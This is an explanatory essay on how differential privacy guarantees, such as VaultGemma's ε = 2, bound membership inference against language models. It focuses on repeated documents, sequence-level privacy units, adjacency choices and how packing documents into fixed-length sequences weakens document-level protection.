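# Differential privacy and membership inference when documents repeat in a language model's training data

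## The question and the ideas it rests on

Differential privacy is a mathematical property of some procedures for analysing data. If a training procedure has it, adding or removing one record changes the probability of any result by no more than a set factor, plus a tiny allowance. The number ε (epsilon) sets that factor, and a smaller ε means one record can make less difference. Computer scientists devised the property in 2006 for statistical databases, where each person often has one row. Developers of language models now use it too, but they train on text from the web, where the same passage can appear many times.

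Suppose a consultant writes a private letter to a patient, naming her and giving a diagnosis, and someone posts it on a forum. Three other sites copy it word for word. A blogger on a fifth site paraphrases it, keeping her name and diagnosis. A company then trains a language model on all five pages and billions of others, and announces a differential privacy guarantee of ε = 2. What can the patient conclude about her letter from this guarantee?

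The figure is realistic. Google trained VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter language model released in September 2025, with a guarantee of ε ≤ 2.0. Google DeepMind's *VaultGemma* page describes the training as a way "to prevent memorization and leaking of training data examples". Whether that amounts to a promise about the patient's letter depends on what counts as a "training data example" and what "prevent" means in terms of probability.

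### Loss, perplexity and memorization

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it outputs a probability for every possible next token. To train it, developers cut their text into sequences, compare the model's prediction at each position with the actual next token, and adjust the model's parameters to make that token more probable. VaultGemma's sequences are 1,024 tokens long. The technical report *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes how the developers split long documents across several sequences and packed short ones into one.

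The quantity that training pushes down is the loss. For one token it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that token, and for a sequence it is the sum over the tokens. Suppose, for simplicity, that each word of "Her biopsy was positive" is one token, and that a model gives these probabilities:

| Token | Probability given the words before it | Loss (−ln of the probability) |
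|---|---|---|
| Her | 1/16 | 2.773 |
| biopsy | 1/64 | 4.159 |
| was | 1/2 | 0.693 |
| positive | 1/2 | 0.693 |

The losses add up to 8.318, an average of 2.079 per token. Perplexity is the exponential of that average, here e^2.079 = 8. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens at every step. If training on the letter raises the probability of "biopsy" after "Her" from 1/64 to 1/4 and changes nothing else, the perplexity falls to 4.

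Low perplexity is weak evidence that a model was trained on a text, because many sentences are easy to predict anyway. Nik Khah (2026), in *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded*, looked up how often sentences from six well-known novels occur in the public training data of an open model. A test based on loss did no better on sentences with hundreds of copies than on sentences with fewer than ten.

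Memorization is a stronger notion. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, define it by what an outsider can extract from the model. A string is "k-eidetic memorized" if some prompt makes the model produce it as the most likely continuation and the string occurs in at most k training examples. Memorization is more worrying when k is small. They generated text with GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, picked out 1,800 suspicious samples, and confirmed that 604 contained verbatim training text. GPT-2's average loss was only about 10% lower on its training data than on new text, so the average loss showed little sign of this memorization.

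One of their experiments bears directly on the letter. A single page in GPT-2's training data listed the same Reddit links repeatedly. When the researchers prompted the largest GPT-2 with the start of such a link and sampled 10,000 continuations, it produced every link they tracked that occurred 33 times or more, and none that occurred 17 times or fewer. By the definition above, all of these links have k = 1, since they sit on one page and GPT-2's developers treated each page as one example. In this experiment, memorization varied with the number of times a link occurred, even though the number of examples containing it stayed the same.

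### Membership inference

Membership inference means deciding, from a trained model, whether a given item was in its training data. This is a more modest goal than extracting text, since the adversary already has the item and wants to know only whether it was used in training. Membership inference can still cause harm. In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) give the example of a model built from the records of patients with one disease. Anyone who learns that a person's record was used to train it also learns that the person has the disease. Their attack trained imitation models on data whose membership they knew, then used these to teach a classifier how a model's outputs differ between records in its training data and other records. Against models trained on hospital discharge records from Texas, the attack was right more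 than 70% of the time.

To score such a test, run it on items whose status is known. Here are made-up counts for 2,000 items:

| | Test answers "member" | Test answers "non-member" |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 items in the training data | 300 | 700 |
| 1,000 items not in the training data | 100 | 900 |

The true-positive rate is the share of members that the test calls members, here 30%. The false-positive rate is the share of non-members that it wrongly calls members, here 10%. The advantage is the difference, 0.20. Blind guessing has an advantage of 0 and a perfect test has an advantage of 1. Two tests with the same advantage can differ in how dangerous they are. A test that flags 20% of members and no non-members has an advantage of 0.20, as does a test with rates of 60% and 40%, but a positive result from the 20% test is far more dangerous because it is always correct.

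*Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues, 2017) introduced this measure and defined it with a game. Someone draws a training set at random from a population, trains a model, and tosses a coin. Depending on the coin, the adversary receives either a record from the training set or a new one drawn from the population, and has to guess which. The advantage is twice the probability of a correct guess, minus one. The test in the table is right on 1,200 of 2,000 items, or 60%, which again gives an advantage of 0.20.

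Under their rules, a fresh draw counts as an outsider even if it matches a record in the training set, so an adversary who answers "member" loses the round. Yeom and colleagues considered such matches exceedingly unlikely in real settings. That seems right for a table of patients but doubtful for web pages, where the fresh draw might be the second site's copy of the letter while the forum's copy is in the training set.

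### The definition of differential privacy

Dwork and Roth (2014), in *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*, describe differential privacy as a data holder's promise to a data subject that allowing the use of their data will not affect them, whatever other information is available. In their example, a study of a medical database shows that smoking causes cancer, and an insurer may then raise a smoker's premiums. They argue that the study has not leaked his information, because it would have reached the same conclusion without his data.

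The formal definition, as Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, give it, replaces "would have reached the same conclusion" with a statement about probabilities. A training procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets D and D′ and every set S of possible outcomes,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

Neighbouring datasets are identical except for one record. The probabilities come from the randomness of training, and S can be any set of trained models, such as all models whose perplexity on the letter is below 10. With ε = 2, e^ε is about 7.4, so if 1% of training runs without a certain record produce such a model, at most about 7.4% of runs with the record do. The inequality also holds with D and D′ swapped, so the record cannot make an outcome much rarer either. The term δ adds a small amount to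 the bound. For VaultGemma it is at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, small enough to ignore when considering one record.

A factor of seven is fairly large, but it is an upper bound for every record and every adversary, including one who knows all the rest of the data. It also limits the advantage of any membership test for distinguishing D from D′.

What differential privacy protects depends on what counts as a "record", which the definition does not specify. *Learning Differentially Private Recurrent Language Models* (McMahan, Ramage and colleagues, 2017) defines a record as all the text of one user, because a person may type the same sensitive phrase several times. For VaultGemma, Google defined it as one sequence of 1,024 tokens.

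### One step of private training

Ordinary training repeats a simple step many thousands of times. The developer takes a batch of records, computes the gradient (the direction in which a small change to the parameters raises the loss fastest), and moves the parameters a little the opposite way. Abadi and colleagues adapted this into DP-SGD, short for differentially private stochastic gradient descent, which is now the standard method. One step of it goes like this:

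1. Draw a random batch. Each record enters independently with the same small probability. VaultGemma's batches held about 518,000 sequences on average.
2. Compute a separate gradient for each record in the batch, and clip it. If the gradient is longer than a chosen limit C, shrink it to length C and keep its direction. A gradient of length 5C becomes one of length C, while one of length 0.4C stays as it is.
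3. Add the clipped gradients together.
4. Add Gaussian noise to every coordinate of the sum, with a standard deviation of σ times C. For VaultGemma σ was about 0.61.
5. Divide by the batch size and move the parameters against the result.

DP-SGD clips each record's gradient to a norm of at most C before summing, so one record can shift the sum by at most C, whatever it contains. The noise is scaled to C too. Without clipping, a gradient could be any size, and an unusual record, such as a page with a rare name and a rare disease on it, may well produce a very large one. Ordinary training often clips as well, but usually after averaging, when one huge gradient may already dominate the average. Random sampling adds protection because an observer does not know which steps used the record. An accounting method then totals the privacy loss over all the steps, 100,000 of them for VaultGemma, to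 give the final ε.

Suppose each of the letter's four verbatim copies is a separate record. The algorithm clips each copy's gradient to length C without comparing records. If all four copies land in the same batch, their gradients are identical and together can shift the sum by 4C, while the noise stays the same. More often, the copies will land in different batches, and each will push the parameters towards the same words at a different point in training. Clipping limits each record's influence as intended, but the text has four records' worth of influence, and with four hundred copies it would have four hundred records' worth.

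There is some evidence that repetition matters in practice. Google tested VaultGemma on about a million passages drawn evenly from its training data, prompting it with 50 tokens and checking whether it produced the next 50, and detected no memorization. In *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, Diwan, Wang and Alabi ran a similar test on 14,460 passages that each occur at least five times in the Pile, a public collection of text. VaultGemma completed 7.6% of them exactly, while Gemma 2 2B, which Google trained on a similar recipe without differential privacy, completed 10.9%. The comparison is rough because Gemma 2 2B is the larger model, which by itself tends to increase memorization, and because Diwan and colleagues had no access to Google's data and had to use the Pile's copy counts as a proxy. Still, the difference between no detected memorization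 and 7.6% is about what one would expect from the arithmetic of clipping.

In Google's announcement *VaultGemma*, Sinha and McKenna (2025) wrote that the model essentially does not know a fact that occurs in a single sequence, but can in general provide one that occurs in many. The patient's diagnosis occurs in about five sequences.

### Record membership and text presence

"Was my letter in the training data?" can mean two things. Record membership is whether one particular record, say the forum's page, was in the data, with everything else held fixed. Text presence is whether the letter was there at all, in any copy or near-copy. For a document that exists once, the two have the same answer. For the letter they can differ:

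| Pages the company collected | Forum page in the data? | Letter in the data? |
|---|---|---|
| None of the five | No | No |
| The forum page only | Yes | Yes |
| The other four only | No | Yes |
| All five | Yes | Yes |

In *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment on a grid of this kind, with natural near-duplicates of news stories in place of the other four pages. They fine-tuned language models on the stories and set a membership test's threshold so that it would wrongly call 1% of absent stories members when no near-duplicate was in the data either. Then they tried the test on absent stories that did have a near-duplicate in the data. It called 99.7% of them members, so it was almost always wrong about record membership but almost always right about text presence.

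The verdict that matters depends on who is asking. A forum owner who wants to prove that the company took a page from the forum needs to tell "the other four only" from "all five", which are neighbouring datasets if each page is one record. The patient doesn't care which site the company visited. She wants to tell "none of the five" from every other case, and the datasets for "none" and "all five" differ by five records.

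## How ε caps the membership-inference advantage

The forum owner wants to tell two neighbouring datasets apart, and ε limits how well any test can do this. At ε = 2, no test can have an advantage above 0.76. This limit follows from the definition of differential privacy in a few lines of algebra.

### An adversary who lacks only a coin toss

The proof uses a game between a developer and an adversary, which Humphries, Rafuse and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Membership Inference Attacks under Data Dependencies*, set out like this:

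1. The developer fixes a training set with one place left open, and two candidates for that place, the records z and z′.
2. The developer tosses a fair coin. On heads z goes into the open place, and on tails z′ does.
3. The developer trains a model on the completed set.
4. The adversary gets the model, both candidates, all the other records and the training algorithm, and guesses how the coin fell.

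Let z be the forum's copy of the letter and z′ a weather report. The adversary then knows the whole corpus apart from one page. Humphries and colleagues rightly consider such an adversary unrealistic, but it suits a proof. An adversary who knows less can't do better, because the one who knows more could ignore the extra information and use the same method.

This adversary could also retrain the model on both datasets and compare the results, so only randomness in training offers any protection. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (Kifer, Abowd and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a census table that counts 52-year-old women. If the table publishes the exact count of 523, an adversary who already knows of 522 women other than Jessie learns that she is also 52. If the census bureau adds random noise, a true count of either 522 or 523 could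 have produced the published figure, and the adversary can only judge which is more likely to have produced it.

### Two inequalities and their sum

Any adversary divides all possible models into a set S, for which it answers "z", and the rest, for which it answers "z′". If D is the dataset with z and D′ is the dataset with z′, the true-positive rate (TPR) is Pr[M(D) ∈ S] and the false-positive rate (FPR) is Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]. Because S can be any set of models, the argument covers a simple perplexity threshold as well as more sophisticated tests.

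Applying the definition of differential privacy to S gives

TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ.

Applying it again to the models outside S, with the two datasets swapped, gives

1 − FPR ≤ e^ε · (1 − TPR) + δ.

So the adversary cannot answer "z" much more often when it is true than when it is false, and the same goes for "z′". Wasserman and Zhou (2008), in *A statistical framework for differential privacy*, proved the first inequality for δ = 0. Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath (2013), in *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy*, proved both inequalities for general δ. They also proved the converse, that if both inequalities hold for every S and every pair of neighbouring datasets, the procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private, so the definition is equivalent to this limit on tests.

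Now add the two lines:

1 + TPR − FPR ≤ e^ε · (1 − TPR + FPR) + 2δ.

The advantage A is TPR − FPR, so this is 1 + A ≤ e^ε · (1 − A) + 2δ. Solving for A gives

A ≤ (e^ε − 1 + 2δ) / (e^ε + 1).

Humphries and colleagues derived the bound in this way. For VaultGemma, with ε = 2, the bound is 6.389 / 8.389, or about 0.76. The δ term does not affect the first nine decimal places.

The formula cannot be improved without knowing more about the procedure than ε and δ. For example, with δ = 0, a "training procedure" could ignore the rest of the corpus and name the record in the open place, giving the correct name with probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε). At ε = 2 that is 88.1%, against 11.9% for the wrong name. The ratio of the two is e², about 7.4, which is the largest the definition allows. An adversary who believes the answer has an advantage of 0.881 − 0.119 = 0.76, the most the formula allows. Kairouz and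 colleagues show that a version of this procedure that also allows for δ reaches every combination of error rates that the two inequalities permit.

The ε to use in the formula depends on what kind of change the guarantee covers. The game replaces z with z′, but some guarantees cover adding or removing a record. The same algebra applies to those if z′ is a blank, so that the coin decides whether z is included at all. Under such a guarantee, replacing one real record with another takes two changes, a removal and an addition, so the privacy loss can be as high as 2ε.

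### The two earlier bounds

Yeom and colleagues proved the first bound on the advantage, e^ε − 1, for δ = 0. Erlingsson, Mironov and colleagues (2019), in *That which we call private*, improved this to 1 − e^(−ε)(1 − δ). With δ = 0, the three bounds compare as follows:

| ε | e^ε − 1 | 1 − e^(−ε) | (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1) | Most correct guesses in the coin game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.105 | 0.095 | 0.050 | 52.5% |
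| 0.5 | 0.649 | 0.393 | 0.245 | 62.2% |
| 1 | 1.718 | 0.632 | 0.462 | 73.1% |
| 2 | 6.389 | 0.865 | 0.762 | 88.1% |
| 4 | 53.6 | 0.982 | 0.964 | 98.2% |
| 8 | 2,980 | 0.9997 | 0.9993 | 99.97% |

The advantage can never exceed 1, so the oldest bound does not limit it for any ε above ln 2, about 0.69. At ε = 8, even the best bound barely limits it.

The earlier bounds are looser because each uses only one of the two inequalities. Yeom and colleagues show that the advantage is at most (e^ε − 1) times the share of members that the adversary misses, then allow that share to be as high as 1, although an adversary who misses every member has no advantage. Erlingsson and colleagues instead allow the adversary to catch every member. By the second inequality, such an adversary must also wrongly flag nearly every non-member, so it has almost no advantage either.

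Both teams proved their bounds for Yeom and colleagues' game of random draws. Humphries and colleagues showed that their tighter bound holds there too, by giving the adversary the rest of the training set and both of the records that could have been drawn. This extra information can only raise the advantage, and it turns the random game into the coin game. The step requires the records to be independent of one another, and the same paper describes a game with dependent records in which the bound fails.

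### What an average advantage hides

The separate inequalities rule out some tests that their sum allows, and they limit confident accusations of membership much more strictly than uncertain ones. The two tests from the previous section both have an advantage of 0.20. With δ = 0, no finite ε permits the test that flags 20% of members and no non-members, because e^ε times zero is zero. The test that flags 60% of members and 40% of non-members is possible at any ε from about 0.41 upwards.

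With ε = 2 and a negligible δ, the best possible test at each false-positive rate looks like this:

| False-positive rate | Highest true-positive rate | Highest advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.74% | 0.006 |
| 1% | 7.4% | 0.064 |
| 5% | 36.9% | 0.319 |
| 11.9% | 88.1% | 0.762 |
| 50% | 93.2% | 0.432 |

The advantage can reach its cap of 0.76 only when the adversary wrongly labels about one non-member in eight as a member. A test that must almost always be right when it answers "member" can identify very few members. In *Revisiting Membership Inference Under Realistic Assumptions*, Jayaraman, Wang and colleagues (2020) derived the cap for a fixed false-positive rate and concluded that the advantage alone is not a reliable measure of leakage.

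By the same reasoning, an attack's results give a lower limit on ε. The made-up test in the previous section flagged 30% of members and 10% of non-members. Its advantage of 0.20 implies only that ε is at least 0.41. The ratio of the two rates implies that e^ε is at least 3, so ε is at least 1.1.

### What a positive result is worth

Suppose the forum has 10,000 pages, and the company trained on a random 1% of them. The forum owner runs the best possible test at ε = 2 with a 1% false-positive rate. On average, it wrongly flags 99 of the 9,900 unused pages and correctly flags at most 7.4 of the 100 used ones. A flagged page therefore has at most a 6.9% chance of having been in the training data (7.4 out of about 106).

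Choosing a different false-positive rate does not help the owner. Thudi, Shumailov and colleagues (2022), in *Bounding Membership Inference*, studied the precision of an attack, meaning the share of its "member" answers that are correct. They assume that the developer draws each record independently from a pool of distinct candidates, and that the record in question enters with probability p. If δ = 0, the precision of any attack on that record is at most

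1 / (1 + e^(−ε) · (1 − p)/p).

This follows from Bayes' rule, because evidence from the model can multiply the odds of membership by at most e^ε. At ε = 2, odds of 1 to 99 become at most 7.4 to 99, which is the 6.9% probability above. A 10% prior can rise to at most 45%, and a 50% prior to 88%, the same figure as in the coin game. The evidence can also lower the odds by at most the same factor, so a 1% prior can fall no further than about 0.14%.

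The starting probability therefore matters as much as ε. Thudi and colleagues suggest that developers with more data than they need should train on a random subset of it. In their tests on two image datasets, the sampling rate affected a strong attack's precision more than ε did. Part of this effect is automatic, because an adversary who always answers "member" is right less often when there are fewer members. But at low sampling rates the attack also improved less on that strategy.

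A nonzero δ weakens the precision cap in a way that the advantage bound does not show. Thudi and colleagues give an example with a model that has a single weight. One record is always in the training data, and a second is included with probability one half. The developer takes one step of DP-SGD with ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵. Including the second record tends to lower the weight by 1, while the noise has a standard deviation of about 4. An adversary who answers "member" only for extremely low weights can get precision arbitrarily close to 100%, whereas with δ = 0 it could never exceed 73%. But under the normal distribution, the adversary's precision exceeds 73% only for weights so low that they occur in roughly one run in ten thousand, even when the record is included.

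VaultGemma's δ is so small that the 6.9% barely changes as long as the adversary would answer "member" in at least one in a million training runs that include the record.

### A ceiling over all adversaries

Everything so far is an upper limit. At ε = 8, the bound allows an almost perfect test, but it may not be possible to build one.

Erlingsson and colleagues show that an attack can fall far short of the limit ε sets. They trained simple classifiers on shopping records with different amounts of noise, then attacked them by flagging records whose loss was below a threshold, chosen to wrongly flag 5% of non-members. One model had ε = 10 by the best accounting method they used, which would allow an attack to catch practically every member, but theirs caught 7.8%. Taken at face value, that result shows only that the true ε is at least ln(7.8/5), or 0.44.

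Part of the gap comes from the accounting. For another of their models, a basic method of adding up the privacy loss over the training steps gave ε = 51.2, a better one gave 4.23, and the best gave 0.5. The model and its noise were the same each time, so a published ε depends partly on the accounting method.

The adversary's ignorance accounts for more of it. *Optimal privacy guarantees for a relaxed threat model* (Kaissis, Ziller and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a hospital that shares a model but never its patient data, so outsiders have to use similar data from elsewhere. In the formal version, the adversary does not know the record that the developer may have added, and so does not know which way it would shift the result. Kaissis, Ziller and colleagues prove that this adversary is weaker because it has to test for a shift in both directions. For example, suppose a single number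 is published with noise whose standard deviation equals the largest shift one record can cause. At a 5% false-positive rate, an adversary who knows the direction detects the record 26% of the time, compared with 17% for an adversary who does not.

A procedure can resist ordinary attacks even if it has no finite ε. *Why Does Differential Privacy with Large Epsilon Defend Against Practical Membership Inference Attacks?* (2024) considers an adversary who knows a pool of records, half of which the developer picked at random for training. It proves that some procedures with no finite ε keep this adversary's success rate to two thirds or less. *Provable Membership Inference Privacy* (2022) explains why this can happen. A procedure might, with some tiny probability, publish a training record outright. An adversary gains almost nothing from this on average, but the person whose record is published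 loses their privacy.

So a large ε is not evidence that an attack works. A failed attack is also not good evidence of privacy, since a later attack may be better. Erlingsson and colleagues call their own attacks fairly simplistic, and Humphries and colleagues point to experiments by Nasr and others in which an adversary with the full powers of the coin game reached the theoretical limit.

### What the proof takes for granted

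The proof covers every test and every adversary, but it does have premises:

1. The two datasets differ in exactly one record.
2. The rest of the corpus is the same whichever way the coin falls. It may be fixed, or drawn at random independently of the record that changes.
3. The adversary's question is whether that one record was used.

All of these hold even when the rest of the corpus contains copies of z. Suppose the four other pages with the letter are certain to be in the training data, and the coin decides only whether the forum's page joins them. The adversary answers "z" when the model's perplexity on the letter is low. Because of the other pages, perhaps 90% of training runs give a low perplexity even without the forum's page. By the second inequality, at ε = 2 at most 98.6% of runs do so with it. The test's advantage is therefore at most 0.09, well under the cap of 0.76, so the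 test reveals little about whether the forum's page was in the training data.

The letter is not hidden. Kifer and colleagues argue, as Dwork and Roth do about the smoker, that a disclosure breaches someone's privacy only if the use of their record caused it. If the record is the forum's page, the diagnosis comes out with or without it, so including the page did not cause the disclosure. This is a sensible way to assign responsibility for the forum owner, but the guarantee is weaker for the patient, who is comparing five pages in the training data with none.

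Copies can also distort measured advantages. In Yeom and colleagues' game, a fresh draw counts as an outsider even if it matches a training record. If a fifth of fresh draws match, even an adversary with a complete list of the training data has an advantage of only 0.8.

Readers of the definition disagree most about whether it assumes that data points are independent. *Differential Privacy as a Causal Property* (Tschantz, Sen and Datta, 2017) traces the dispute to a confusion between cause and association. In its example, Ada and her son Byron consider joining a differentially private survey about a genetic disease. If Ada changes the answer on her form, one data point changes, and ε limits the effect on the result whatever Byron has written, with no assumption of independence. If her genes had been different, though, Byron's answer might have been different too, and the effect could be twice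 as large. An adversary can learn about Ada's health from both forms, and the ε for one form does not cap what the two reveal together. The blogger's paraphrase depends on the letter much as Byron's answer depends on Ada's genes. Deleting the forum's page from the corpus does not remove the paraphrase, but the paraphrase would not exist if the letter had never leaked.

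## What counts as one record when the private thing is a document

Differential privacy limits how well a membership test can distinguish two datasets that differ in one record, and the developer chooses what a record is. Developers of language models usually choose a sequence with a fixed number of tokens. A patient who worries about a letter wants the whole document protected, or everything anyone has written about her. The same ε gives a different guarantee for each of these choices of record.

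### Sequences, documents and users

The inequality that defines differential privacy is the same in all three cases. Only the neighbouring datasets change.

- Under a sequence-level guarantee, the dataset is a list of token sequences of equal length, and neighbouring datasets differ in one sequence.
- Under a document-level guarantee, the dataset is a list of documents. *NoEsis* (2025), a paper on adapting language models to several domains, gives a definition in which documents can have any length and one of the two neighbouring datasets lacks a single document.
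- Under a user-level guarantee, the kind that McMahan and colleagues use, neighbouring datasets differ in all the text of one user.

In email data, protecting each record can be very different from protecting each user. Chua, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned GPT-2 on emails from the Enron Corporation and counted each sender as a user. The median sender had two records, the average was 13.2, and one sender had 5,049. A record-level guarantee protects each email equally, so it gives the sender with 5,049 emails much weaker protection for their correspondence as a whole than it gives someone who sent one.

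Even a user-level guarantee might not protect the patient. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a guide to making private synthetic data, points out that if each email belongs only to its sender, a person's secrets may be unprotected in emails they received but did not write. Likewise, the consultant wrote the letter, somebody else posted it, and the patient may not have an account on the forum. The guide also notes that developers almost never have reliable labels for every person their data concerns, so "user-level" usually means "account-level".

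Ponomareva, Hazimeh and colleagues (2023) explain in *How to DP-fy ML* that sequence length, normally a performance setting, also determines what the guarantee means in private training. Cutting the same corpus into shorter sequences gives more records, each a smaller share of the whole, which makes a low ε easier to reach but leaves less text under each guarantee. A document of 3,000 tokens spans three or four sequences of 1,024 tokens, but 24 or 25 sequences of 128. Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues consider it largely meaningless to compare the quality of private synthetic text across different privacy units.

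### Removing, blanking and replacing

Developers also choose how neighbouring datasets may differ in their one record. This choice is called the adjacency, and there are three common versions:

1. Add/remove: one dataset has the record, and the other is one record shorter.
2. Zeroing-out: both datasets have the same length, but one has a blank in place of the record. In DP-SGD the blank's gradient is zero.
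3. Replacement: one dataset has a different real record in the same place.

Zeroing-out replaces a record with a blank, which keeps the dataset the same size. Chua, Kumar and colleagues (2024) point out in *Scalable DP-SGD* that common ways of forming fixed-size batches need the number of records to be a multiple of the batch size, so a dataset with one record fewer would not fit. Google used their accounting method for VaultGemma, with zeroing-out adjacency.

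At the same ε, add/remove and zeroing-out guarantees mean practically the same thing, but Ponomareva, Hazimeh and colleagues describe a replacement guarantee as roughly twice as strong. With clipping, removing a record shifts the sum of gradients by at most C, but replacing it can shift the sum by as much as 2C if the new record's gradient points the opposite way, so the same noise hides a replacement less well.

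The difference matters when an adversary knows that the forum page was in the training data and wants to know whether the diagnosis on it was positive or negative, because this adversary is choosing between two versions of a record. Pradhan, Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues (2025) tested this case in *Beyond Membership* by training models with DP-SGD and swapping one record for another built to pull the model the opposite way. The leakage they measured was higher than the ε from add/remove accounting allows, but within the ε from replacement accounting.

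Converting an add/remove or zeroing-out guarantee into a replacement guarantee doubles ε and multiplies δ by 1 + e^ε. For VaultGemma this gives ε = 4 and δ of about 9.2 × 10⁻¹⁰, which raises the cap on the advantage from 0.76 to 0.96. The true figure is probably lower, since the conversion ignores how DP-SGD works. Pradhan and colleagues argue for computing the replacement guarantee directly.

Two published values of ε are therefore comparable only if both the unit and the adjacency match. Here is VaultGemma next to three earlier models that Ponomareva, Hazimeh and colleagues list:

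| Model | ε | One record | Adjacency |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, trained from scratch | 5.36 | 128 tokens | add/remove |
| T5, trained from scratch | 6.06 | 626 tokens | add/remove |
| VaultGemma | 2.0 | 1,024 tokens | zeroing-out |
| Spanish next-word model for Gboard, Google's phone keyboard | 8.9 | everything from one device | zeroing-out |

VaultGemma has the lowest ε (2.0) and Gboard the highest (8.9), but the two guarantees protect different amounts of text. If somebody types the same private phrase on their phone a hundred times, Gboard's ε applies to all hundred copies together, whereas VaultGemma's applies to a single occurrence of a passage of perhaps 750 English words.

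### How Google turned documents into records

Google trained VaultGemma on the dataset it had used for Gemma 2 27B, about 13 trillion tokens of mostly English web pages, code and scientific articles. The technical report *VaultGemma* says the developers first sampled documents from many sources into a training mixture, weighting the sources according to quality. They could sample one document up to seven times, though for most sources the maximum was fewer than three. They then split and packed the sampled documents into sequences of 1,024 tokens, which became the records for DP-SGD.

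A document can recur in training in two ways, and the published ε covers only one of them. First, training can reuse the same sequence. If the mixture had about 13 trillion tokens, it made about 12.7 billion sequences. Training used 100,000 batches of about 518,000 sequences, or about 51.8 billion in all, so it used each sequence about four times on average. The guarantee of ε ≤ 2 accounts for this reuse. Second, the developers could sample the same document into the mixture more than once. The guarantee does not account for this repetition, because each repeat filled new sequences, and the technical report counts repeated sequences as separate privacy units.

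The developers chose sequences of 1,024 tokens because shorter sequences take less computing power to process, which allowed the very large batches that private training needs. This was a sensible engineering decision, but it also fixed how much text the privacy guarantee protects as one unit.

VaultGemma's δ of 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ is small for a single sequence but less reassuring across a corpus of 12.7 billion sequences. Ponomareva, Hazimeh and colleagues repeat the usual advice that δ should be much smaller than one divided by the number of records. In the worst case that the definition allows, a procedure could reveal each record outright with probability δ, which here would expose about 1.4 sequences on average. Ponomareva and colleagues add that the Gaussian noise in DP-SGD does not fail in this abrupt way, so the figure is a reason to be careful with the definition rather than a prediction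 about VaultGemma.

### From sequences to a document

Suppose the developers join all the sampled documents into one long stream and cut it into sequences of 1,024 tokens. A 200-token letter usually falls inside one sequence, but for 199 of the 1,024 possible starting positions, or about 19%, a cut splits it across two. A 3,000-token document spans four sequences for 951 of the starting positions and three for the rest. A document of n tokens spans 1 + (n − 1)/1,024 sequences on average.

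Repeated sampling multiplies these counts:

| | 200-token letter | 3,000-token document |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled once | 1 or 2 sequences | 3 or 4 sequences |
| Sampled twice | up to 4 | up to 8 |
| Sampled seven times | up to 14 | up to 28 |

If each sequence is used four times, the 28 sequences would enter training batches about 110 times. These counts exclude copies on other sites, and the patient's letter appears word for word on four sites.

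VaultGemma's ε ≤ 2 holds for each of the 28 sequences separately. Group privacy gives only a weaker guarantee for all 28 together. The repeats would be hard to find by searching for identical sequences, because the document probably appears at a different place in the stream each time the developers sample it, so it is cut at different points in the text.

The number of sequences can also understate the number of changes. A short letter shares its sequence with other documents, so removing the letter leaves a different real sequence instead of a blank one. Under zeroing-out adjacency, this counts as two changes, one to blank the old sequence and one to fill in the new one. A 3,000-token document that touches four sequences typically fills the middle two and shares the first and last, which makes six changes, or 42 with seven samplings.

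The doubling is a worst case, but it comes from a real effect of how DP-SGD clips gradients. DP-SGD computes one gradient for the whole sequence and clips it as a whole. Suppose the letter's gradient is very large, and the other documents' gradient is small and points the opposite way. The clipped gradient then points roughly in the letter's direction if the letter is in the sequence, and in the opposite direction if it is removed.

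### Removing a document moves the cuts

Counting the sequences that a document touches assumes that the other sequences would be the same without it. If the developers join documents end to end before cutting, this is false. Take a page A of 900 tokens, then the 200-token letter, then a page B of 1,500 tokens and a long page C. Cutting every 1,024 tokens gives:

| | With the letter | Without the letter |
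|---|---|---|
| Sequence 1 | A (900 tokens), letter (124) | A (900), B (124) |
| Sequence 2 | letter (76), B (948) | B (1,024) |
| Sequence 3 | B (552), C (472) | B (352), C (672) |

The letter touches only the first two sequences, but every later sequence changes too, because all the text after the letter moves forward by 200 tokens. Two corpora that differ in one document can therefore produce lists of sequences that differ in every entry from the letter to the end of the stream. In a large corpus that could be billions of records, too many for any group-privacy bound to be useful. If the developers pack the corpus in separate batches of files, the shift ends with the batch, but a great many sequences may still change.

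In practice this shift probably leaks very little about the letter, because the model trains on nearly the same text with or without the letter, only cut in different places. But a privacy guarantee has to hold against an adversary who knows the rest of the corpus and could work out the sequences in both cases, and there is no proof that counting the letter as one or two records is enough against that adversary.

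There are two simple ways to make the count valid. One is to keep the cuts fixed by comparing the corpus with one in which a blank of the same length replaces the letter. The resulting guarantee hides the letter's contents but not the presence of a 200-token text at that position. The other is to start every document in a new sequence and pad the remainder. Removing a document then affects only its own sequences, but a 200-token letter takes up a sequence that is 80% padding, which is the waste packing is meant to avoid.

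Developers still pack documents this way. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes joining documents with a marker at the end of each and splitting the result into fixed sequences of 16K tokens. The developers also mask attention between documents, so that the model predicts each token only from earlier tokens of the same document. In private training, this masking would stop the letter from affecting predictions on its neighbours' text, but the documents' shared gradient would still be clipped, and the letter would still shift where the sequences are cut.

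Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues recommend turning packing off when using standard tools to fine-tune a model privately. They write that developers who do pack need to adjust the noise or the accounting, and should use group privacy or a similar correction when packing splits one example in two. They also warn about methods that pack documents together by similarity, because one document then affects where the others go.

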